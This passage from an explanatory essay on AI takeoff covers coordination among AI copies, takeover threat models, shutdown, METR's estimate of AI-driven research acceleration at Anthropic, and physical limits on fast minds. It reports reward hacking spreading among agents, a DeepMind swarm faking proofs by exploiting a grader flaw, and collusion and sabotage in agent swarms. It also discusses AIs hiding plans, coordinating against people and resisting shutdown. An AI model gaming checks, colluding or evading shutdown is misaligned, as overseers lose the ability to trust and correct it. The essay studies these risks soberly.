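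Anthropic's two formalisations of Fermat's Last Theorem come closer to a direct test of what extra copies add. The first took 11 days and required proofs of 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group whose members helped to build the platform used for it. The platform arranged the statements in a shared tree so that agents could work on different branches in parallel. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that dozens of agents produced the first version and that 1,000 agents later reproduced it with a newer model. Anthropic says the newer model's proof took 30 hours. If that was the run with 1,000 agents, Anthropic used between 10 and 40 times as many agents to finish about nine times as fast. The newer model was also better and produced text more quickly, so the extra copies explain only part of the speedup,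 though they still helped a good deal, even on a single theorem.

Searching a large collection is easier to divide among many agents. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its agents had found a previously unknown enzyme system in DNA databases. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a survey of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) puts the number of agents at about 950. They worked for 21 hours, a total of about 20,000 agent-hours, or roughly ten years of a person's working time. They picked 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). One agent noticed the crucial feature, a pattern of repeats, by reading the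 DNA sequences directly. An ordinary search program would probably have missed it, because such programs look only for features specified beforehand.

The agents hardly needed to cooperate. Each could examine its own part of the data, and 950 agents have a better chance of spotting something odd than one. How much the agents did on their own is disputed. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that the company's scientists gave "only high-level direction". Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports the view of Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, that the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more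 than Anthropic suggested. Nobody yet knew what the enzyme system does, and finding out would take laboratory work, which more agents reading DNA could not replace.

A critic who tried to turn Karnofsky's essay into a realistic scenario for 2036 doubted that anyone could use hundreds of millions of new workers well within a year. If a manager at a trading firm suddenly received a million extra staff, somebody would have to write their job descriptions, put them in a hierarchy and stop them from getting in each other's way. A thousand analysts would be harder to manage than a thousand robots in a mine. Turning research into products also involves trials, regulators and customers. The critic allowed that scientific research might be easy to divide among many workers, and that more capable AIs could supervise the others.

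This is a good objection to assuming that 300 million copies would be as useful as 300 million experienced employees from the first day, but it is less convincing as a permanent limit. Amdahl's law applies to one project at a time, and a population that runs out of useful work on one theorem can start on another. Human economies grew to billions of workers in the same way, though they took centuries to develop the firms and markets that coordinate the work.

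### Would the copies act together?

Karnofsky assumes that the AIs coordinate, and a population of 300 million is much less frightening if they don't. Even copies of one model have different instructions and information, and often different employers. Amodei thinks that AI models take on a wide range of humanlike motivations from the text they learn from, and that it is a mistake to assume they pursue a single, coherent goal. He still worries that some could develop coherent, persistent and destructive behaviour.

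One commenter on Karnofsky's essay expected the companies that run AIs to use other AIs to monitor them, and asked how systems with different owners would come to trust each other. Most ways for AIs to establish trust would also help their overseers. If AIs could inspect one another's intentions, people could use the same methods on them, and if AIs plotted through ordinary messages, an investigator could pose as one of them. Karnofsky replied that this assumed oversight techniques would work, which he did not take for granted. He was arguing only that AIs could win if they aimed to defeat humanity.

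So far, AI agents cooperate best when someone gives them clear roles. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with swarms of Claude agents. The agents worked together efficiently when each could treat the others like tools, with defined requests and results, but struggled as lasting peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on everyday tasks such as sharing a budget or placing a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some teams stalled as they grew. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped when the agents shared a budget. A large population of AIs might therefore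 need something like a government before it could act together, and people could target its leaders or lines of communication.

However, agents can end up doing the same wrong thing without a government or a plan. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by writing code that the rules forbade. An honest agent could fail the test or report it. In one experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Once a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the work, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. Rejection was a weak deterrent. An AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, which nearly always carried a note that the reviewer had rejected it.

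Vaid's 17 experiments used 20,111 agents in total, but the largest groups were networks of 256, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheat in each network, along with 64 honest agents. Over the next few rounds, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30%. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, only 12% of agents cheated after the same number of rounds.

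This weakens the case for having a thousand copies check each other's work, because their mistakes may not be independent. It is weaker evidence for Karnofsky's premise, because the agents were copying a visible shortcut in a record that any supervisor could read, and they did not have to keep a secret or make sacrifices for a common aim. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

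A swarm of 100 agents at Google DeepMind split into factions. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one agent found a flaw in the program that graded mathematical proofs. Others found its fake proofs in a shared library, and the swarm "solved" the 34 remaining problems in 27 minutes. But about 24% of the agents objected, according to the technology site tbreak. They checked the fakes, warned others, filed complaints and proposed stricter checks, which they had no way to enforce. In another case from 2026, there was no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the bad behaviour. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests this may be because agents were unlikely to find the message board where it spread unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

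### Could people switch them off?

The most obvious defence against software is to turn off the computers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, but he doesn't find it very reassuring. He expects companies and governments to put AIs to work throughout the economy because it pays, and to give some of them control over robots and weapons. The AIs could behave well while their numbers grew, and by the time people wanted to shut them down, doing so might be very costly. He also thinks a large enough population would probably find some way to protect itself, though he calls the details speculative.

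This reply is stronger for a world that has depended on AI for years than for the first months after a breakthrough. At the start, all 300 million copies would be running on one developer's machines, and a single decision could stop them, however many there were. They would avoid being shut down only if nobody noticed a problem or nobody was willing to act, and either could also happen with far fewer copies.

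Karnofsky thinks running only a few AIs would not remove the danger either, because anyone who gained the use of enough of the world's other computers could quickly create a large population of AIs. He borrows an image from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A limit on the number of copies is therefore only as effective as the control over who can use the hardware.

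Another common objection is that many companies and governments would have AIs, so none could overpower the rest. Karnofsky thinks this is a reasonable answer to many stories about new weapons. But he argues that it fails if the AIs on all sides are willing to cooperate against people, because then only the total numbers and resources of AIs and humans matter. AIs built by rival states would have to trust one another enough to side against their owners, which is a much stronger assumption than cooperation among copies in one company.

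The critic with the 2036 scenario thought that rivalry between states would shape events long before such an alliance could form. The first developer might be alone for only six months to two years. Its government would probably direct the AIs towards weapons, surveillance and natural resources, and its rivals might attack rather than wait. The critic still found an AI takeover plausible, but did not think it depended on hundreds of millions of copies. A much smaller number in charge of important military systems could be more dangerous than a huge number writing software.

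Karnofsky expects some warning signs before an attack, but he doubts that people would act on them in time. He points out that civil wars and revolutions have warning signs too, yet people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning together. The comparison also suggests that a large AI conspiracy would be hard to keep secret. If each of 300 million copies had a one-in-a-million chance of giving the plan away, people could expect about 300 warnings. But the copies might all keep quiet if whatever made one loyal to the plan had made them all loyal.

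## How quickly could AI improve, and how fast is it improving now?

A fast mind of human quality would need a better design to get past its limits, and the AI copies Karnofsky describes would need more efficient software to grow from hundreds of millions into billions. Both arguments therefore depend on how quickly AI improves, which could change a great deal once AI does AI research.

### Bostrom's formula

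Bostrom expresses the pace of improvement as a fraction:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the effort that people and machines put into making a system smarter. *Recalcitrance* is how much effort each further gain takes. The system improves twice as fast if optimization power doubles or recalcitrance halves.

While people do all the research, the research effort grows only as fast as developers can hire researchers and buy equipment. If the AI does part of the research, each improvement also adds to the effort behind the next one. Bostrom uses the term *crossover* for the point after which the AI's own work drives most of its improvement. *Superintelligence 6*, another instalment of Grace's reading group, gives an example of how weak the feedback is long before that point. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster and its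 staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast.

Even after the crossover, improvement need not accelerate, because further gains may get harder as fast as the AI gets better at finding them. Suppose an AI does all the research on itself, its effort is proportional to its intelligence, and its first doubling takes a year. The later doublings then depend entirely on the difficulty:

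| With each doubling of intelligence, further gains become | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling | All four doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| half as hard | 6 months | 3 months | 6 weeks | just under 2 years |
| no harder | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 4 years |
| twice as hard | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years | 15 years |

In the top row, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years, so something outside the formula, such as a shortage of chips, would have to end the process. The formula also requires a unit of intelligence, and there is no obvious one. One of Grace's readers asked whether a more powerful computer is twice as smart because it calculates twice as many square roots, or smarter by a fixed amount because it forecasts the weather a few days further ahead.

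Bostrom thought AI might well become easier to improve around human level. A project might lack only one key insight, an AI that had learned to read well could absorb the whole internet, and a promising project could buy much more hardware. Grace replied that developers would probably have used up the gains from reading and hardware on the way to human level, and that each could give only a single boost. Grace's point about reading has held for language models, which developers trained on much of the internet's text long before the models could do research. Grace agreed that effort would rise as AI attracted more interest, but saw little evidence in Bostrom's chapter that one project's effort could come to rival the rest of the world's.

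Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one. A slow takeoff would let people try one policy after another, train new experts and build new institutions. In a moderate one, they would have to rely on existing laws and agencies. In a fast one, they might lose control before most officials had heard anything was happening.

### Christiano's gradual takeoff

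The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took a different view in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which he and Yudkowsky debated in 2021. He expected world output to double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas world output grows by about 3% a year and so doubles in about 23 years.

Christiano argued that before anyone has incredibly powerful AI, someone will have very powerful AI that already brings nearly as much growth and military strength. A "slow" takeoff in his sense therefore means that AI changes the world sooner, before superintelligence exists. The obvious counterexample is the human brain, which differs little from a chimpanzee's but has had a vastly greater effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers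 do try to make AI useful, so he expected its usefulness to rise fairly smoothly.

Yudkowsky thought an earlier system with 95% of a later one's technology could easily have almost none of its effect. For example, the prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first aeroplane were not versions of it that flew 80% slower. Similarly, an AI that could hide only 95% of its plans would have reason to behave well, but one that could hide all of them might strike. He mainly expected economic growth to stay at around 5% a year until the world suddenly ended. He also expected regulation to keep AI from transforming the economy before then. He said people could already design a vaccine in a day, and that bureaucracy took up the rest of the time needed to release one.

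Christiano's version would give people more warning but still put institutions under great strain. A government that served four years from the start of the four-year doubling would leave an economy twice as large, compared with about 13% larger at today's growth rate. A regulator that took three years to write a rule would finish it in an economy two-thirds bigger than the one it had studied, probably with different leading industries. Soon after the four-year doubling, the economy might double in a year.

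World output has not come anywhere near 19% growth. The best evidence of acceleration so far comes from inside one AI company.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimates how much faster Anthropic's models are improving and how much of the change comes from AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two or three full-time staff working inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026)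 adds that METR saw employee surveys and scores for unreleased models, but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score so that researchers can compare models evaluated on different tests. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

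Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower because it covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear criteria for success.

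When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the change since then, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. These explanations have very different implications, and the public evidence does not show which is right.

The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, in an otherwise unchanged trend. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made that interpretation much less plausible. A government that watched only public releases might therefore notice an acceleration late.

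METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, but thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times the old one. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.3 times the old one.

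Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full text would leave a good deal of uncertainty.

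The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company reaches it when capabilities advance twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version of the same document. There it gave a central estimate just under 2, called this more likely too high than too low, and allowed that the true figure might be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said the models might already have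 crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Plausible estimates run from 1.3 to 3, so there is a lot of room to argue about whether a rule that takes effect at exactly 2 should apply yet.

### How much faster is the research itself?

If a company's models improve twice as fast, its researchers must be getting much more than twice as much done. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used METR's estimate to work out how much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

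A model's capability depends on how much computation goes into training it and how efficient its algorithms are. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress per year. If training computation still contributes one unit, algorithms must contribute three for the total to double from two to four. Cotra thinks algorithmic progress would have to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

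Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter about equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experimental computation. If computation grows no faster than before, making discoveries two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. The easiest discoveries are also made first, so keeping up the faster pace for several months requires even more labour. Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic's researchers now work as if they were ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

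The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If labour counted for two-thirds of the result instead of half, tripling the rate of discovery would take about five times as much labour, not nine. Cotra also says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower than ten.

Cotra uses "ten times" to mean that researchers work as if in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. She does not mean that each researcher becomes a team of ten, because a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much valuable work done. If she is right, a tenfold speed-up in everything researchers do only doubles the pace of improvement, because their experiments still need computation, and the supply of computation grows no faster than before.

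Other figures can overstate the speed-up. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that AI was very unlikely to be helping technical staff as much as if they could do four hours' work in every hour. Anthropic's engineers were contributing eight times as much code by the second quarter of 2026, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware reports that on a test of how much each new model can speed up some training code, the best result rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. But that task is narrow and easily measured, unlike most research.

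*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's tests of public models on skills that matter for AI research. METR rates a task by how long it takes a person and tracks the longest tasks that models can complete. That length had been doubling every four months, or growing eightfold a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

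These results don't contradict the estimate for Anthropic, which covers well-specified tasks and includes unreleased models. But if humans still have to decide which experiments are worth running, that could limit how much the rest of the research can speed up. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer immediately, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to use for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

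### Will the acceleration feed on itself?

A single doubling of the pace would be important but not an explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether AI's contribution to research could make progress keep accelerating even if the supply of computing power stayed fixed. He divides this feedback loop into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, that labour increases total research effort, and that effort produces more capable AI. The first two links determine how quickly Bostrom's optimization power grows, and the last depends on recalcitrance.

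Davidson thinks METR's findings show that AI supplies much more labour than he had expected for each gain in capability. They tell him less about whether extra labour stays useful when computation is scarce. The findings count against the extreme view that more labour barely helps, but not against the view he finds more plausible, that a shortage of computation will cap progress at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only at scales that nobody has yet reached, so researchers could not discover them without larger training runs. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible ones. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion is now more likely but "could still go either way". Even without one, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress much faster.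 (Whether physical technology would speed up as well is a separate question.)

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, reacted more strongly. Five days after METR's report, the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Roughly, this means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had previously given this a 50% chance before 2029. The group's members also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

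The group estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty about the inputs. Extrapolating from the speed-ups reported by staff gave mid-2028, and Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027. The group's full model includes the feedback from AI research. It gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulated futures that matched an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026, and a later date when they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May.

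Most of these methods start from Anthropic's data or from METR's analysis of it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high. Keeping only the simulations that match the estimate assumes that the estimate is right.

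In a November 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano warned of very rapid progress and a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. A takeover that soon would come before world output had doubled over any four-year period. That is closer to what Yudkowsky expected in 2021 than to the gradual path in Christiano's own essay.

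Mowshowitz also takes the danger seriously, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence that year as the default. Others doubt that faster research will necessarily have such dramatic results. At a July 2025 workshop described in *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, experts disagreed about how likely a rapid acceleration was. Some observers regard AI's role in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that METR found models falling short on open-ended tasks, and said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. *METR Time Horizons* forecast that progress on METR's tasks would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning would by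 then already take up a large share of developers' computation.

### How far can we trust the forecasts?

Many people revised their forecasts after METR's report because they had expected less acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Mowshowitz had already made major changes to his own forecasts, so he made only minor ones after the report. He argues that anyone who needed to make major changes had been misjudging the pace.

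In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year, the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours on this measure, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because it had few tasks long enough to test the model.

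These misses are a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume AI will soon slow down, but much weaker evidence for any particular takeoff date. The misses all come from a single period of rapid progress, and Greenblatt's forecast was too low only if METR's main estimate is right. Benchmark results are also far easier to define than an AI that can replace a research team.

Forecasts of takeoff have also moved in both directions. When the AI Futures Project revised its model in December 2025, its median date for fully automated coding moved three to five years later than in *AI 2027*. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes most of the change to better modelling rather than new evidence. About three months later, the group moved Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In a note to *AI 2027*'s *Takeoff Forecast*, the group admits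 that it relied substantially on intuition because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

Mowshowitz therefore advises against betting on one date. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback in case the crucial events come later.

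## Does the physical world hold a fast mind back?

If AI improves as quickly as the boldest forecasters expect, it may soon design machines, drugs and weapons far faster than people can. But somebody still has to test and build them, often with someone else's permission, and those steps can take a long time however fast the designer thinks.

### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, gave this objection its best-known form in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog, The Technium. He was answering people who expected a smarter-than-human AI to transform the world within days. In the scenario he quoted, which resembles the end of Yudkowsky's alien story, the AI takes over the internet's unused computing power within hours, solves protein folding in a few more, and emails orders to laboratories. Two days later it receives proteins that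 assemble themselves into a tiny machine, which can build better ones. Kelly wrote that "not much" would really happen the day after such an AI appeared.

Kelly used "thinkism" to mean the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argued that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading every paper ever written, because the papers don't contain enough data. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Simulations can run faster, but someone has to check them against the real process, which takes its usual time. Kelly accepted that AI would speed up science but denied that the results would be instant.

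Protein folding, the example in the scenario, has since provided evidence for both sides. DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict in minutes the shape of a protein that a laboratory might have needed months or years to determine. But it learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades.

Michael Anissimov, a writer on AI, replied to Kelly in *Think Twice* (2013) that a better mind might need much less data than Kelly supposed, because people have often had everything they needed for an invention without making it. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for hot-air balloons, but the first known flight was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, yet nobody saw a cell through one until the 1660s. Anissimov suggested that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn. A fast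 mind of ordinary ability might also find some overlooked inventions, since it would have centuries of its own time to search what people already know, but it is unclear whether any of them would be decisive.

He also thought an AI could speed up the experiments themselves by running each one faster, using less material, running many side by side and choosing the most useful ones. He described a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at once with 23 nanolitres of each. Smaller apparatus can also save time. An experimenter could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond one millimetre inside a tiny vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. The grain would fall in about 14 milliseconds and the weights in about 3.4 seconds, so the small experiment is more than 200 times as fast. But a cell does not divide any sooner in a smaller dish. Anissimov proposed imitating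 cells with artificial chemical networks that run faster, though someone would have to check that the imitation behaved like a real cell.

His historical evidence that research can speed up was the Second World War, when radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers all appeared within about six years. He guessed that innovation was three to four times as fast as before the war. Some of this work had begun in the 1930s, but the example shows that money and urgency can shorten physical research even when nobody thinks faster.

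### Amdahl's law

How much a fast mind gains depends on how much of a project is thinking. Amdahl's law, which limits what extra copies can add, applies to speed as well. If thinking makes up a share *p* of a project and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

times as fast. Take a 100-day project with 90 days of thinking and 10 days of laboratory work. At 1,000 times human speed, the thinking takes a little over two hours, but the laboratory work still takes ten days. The project as a whole is only about 9.9 times as fast. Raising the speed from a thousand to a million would save just those two hours.

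| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking is 10 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast | 1,000,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

The law treats the division between thinking and other work as fixed, but a fast mind could change it. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed could do 1,000 days' worth of extra planning in one day, which would save time if it made two days of experiments unnecessary. It could also work on other projects while it waited for experiments to finish, as extra copies could.

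Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, calculated how much AI could shorten a three-year biomedical project with 24 months of thinking and 12 months of laboratory work. If only the thinking speeds up, by a factor of 100, the project takes 12.2 months. If automation also makes most of the laboratory work 25 times as fast, it takes 3.6 months. Biological processes that can't be sped up, such as cell growth, take three of those months. Seven of the eight senior researchers they consulted thought the 25-fold speed-up of experiments was too optimistic. One researcher pointed out that a study of an effect three months after treatment has to last at least three months.

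Human approvals take time too. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite averages of 50 to 138 days for ethics approval. In one study, peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spent only about six hours on each review. But people can waive approvals, unlike biological limits such as the time a cell takes to grow. A government in a hurry could shorten these delays, and an AI working in secret wouldn't submit its plans to an ethics committee. It would have to wait only when it needed help from people who insisted on the rules, such as the staff of an outside laboratory.

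Early signs suggest that AI is already moving the delays in research from thinking to testing. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of them said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, and that 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The survey recruited scientists through online panels, so it may overrepresent frequent AI users. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can still run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

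### Luuk's model

Amdahl's law doesn't consider whether the AI chooses good experiments. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models this choice. An agent faces a pool of hypotheses, and a fraction *r* of them are productive, which means that testing them would bring some gain. The agent's intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β, it picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of picking a productive hypothesis is therefore

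β + (1 − β) × *r*.

Luuk gives an ordinary agent a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one a β of 0.9. If one hypothesis in twenty is productive, the ordinary agent picks a productive one 14.5% of the time and the superintelligent agent 90.5% of the time. The advantage *M* of the more intelligent agent is the ratio of the two chances:

*M* = (β<sub>high</sub> + (1 − β<sub>high</sub>) × *r*) ÷ (β<sub>low</sub> + (1 − β<sub>low</sub>) × *r*) = 0.905 ÷ 0.145 ≈ 6.2

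The superintelligent agent therefore reaches its next productive test 6.2 times as fast, on average. If every hypothesis is productive, *M* is 1, because neither agent can choose badly. As productive hypotheses become rarer, random picks succeed less often and *M* approaches a ceiling of β<sub>high</sub> ÷ β<sub>low</sub>, which is 9 here. Even a perfect chooser, with a β of 1, would be at most ten times as fast as the ordinary agent.

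Luuk then simulated the search in six scenarios. Each has 100 real hypotheses, whose value depends on what the agent has already adopted, and some of them become testable only after the agent has confirmed others. Most scenarios add useless hypotheses as distractions. A test takes 1 unit of time in a digital field and 100 units in a physical one. The table gives the average time, over 100 runs, until the agent has made all the gains it can:

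| Scenario | Ordinary agent (β = 0.1) | Superintelligent agent (β = 0.9) | Perfect chooser (β = 1) | Advantage of the superintelligent agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots: 70% known at the start, no added distractions | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Disaster waiting to happen: 70% known, 3 distractions per real hypothesis | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital: 10% known, 9 distractions per real hypothesis | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
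| Digital, with authorization delays | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical: 10% known, 9 distractions per real hypothesis | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with authorization delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

Without delays, the perfect chooser needs 902 units of time in the physical scenario and 9.4 in the digital one. The gap comes almost entirely from the assumption that a physical test takes 100 times as long, since the perfect chooser runs about nine tests in either case. The simulation therefore doesn't measure how slow physical research is. If a physical test takes a week, the physical search takes about two months and the digital search takes 16 hours. If a physical test takes a year, the physical search takes nine years. Two months is too long for a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense, but a regulator that needs 180 days to respond would still be too late.

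The ceiling also depends on numbers that Luuk chose. Compared with an agent whose β is 0.009, the ceiling is 100, and the superintelligent agent was 55 times as fast in the physical scenario. Nobody has measured the β of a human scientist, so we don't know which comparison is more realistic.

The model also assumes that thinking takes no time, and β describes only how well an agent chooses. In the model, a mind that thought a million times as fast as a person would gain nothing unless the extra thought improved its choices. The model therefore understates the benefit of speed, because real scientists spend a lot of time thinking between experiments. In the three-year biomedical project, thinking takes two-thirds of the time, and a fast mind would save nearly all of that. To go any faster, it would need better judgement, faster tests or more laboratories.

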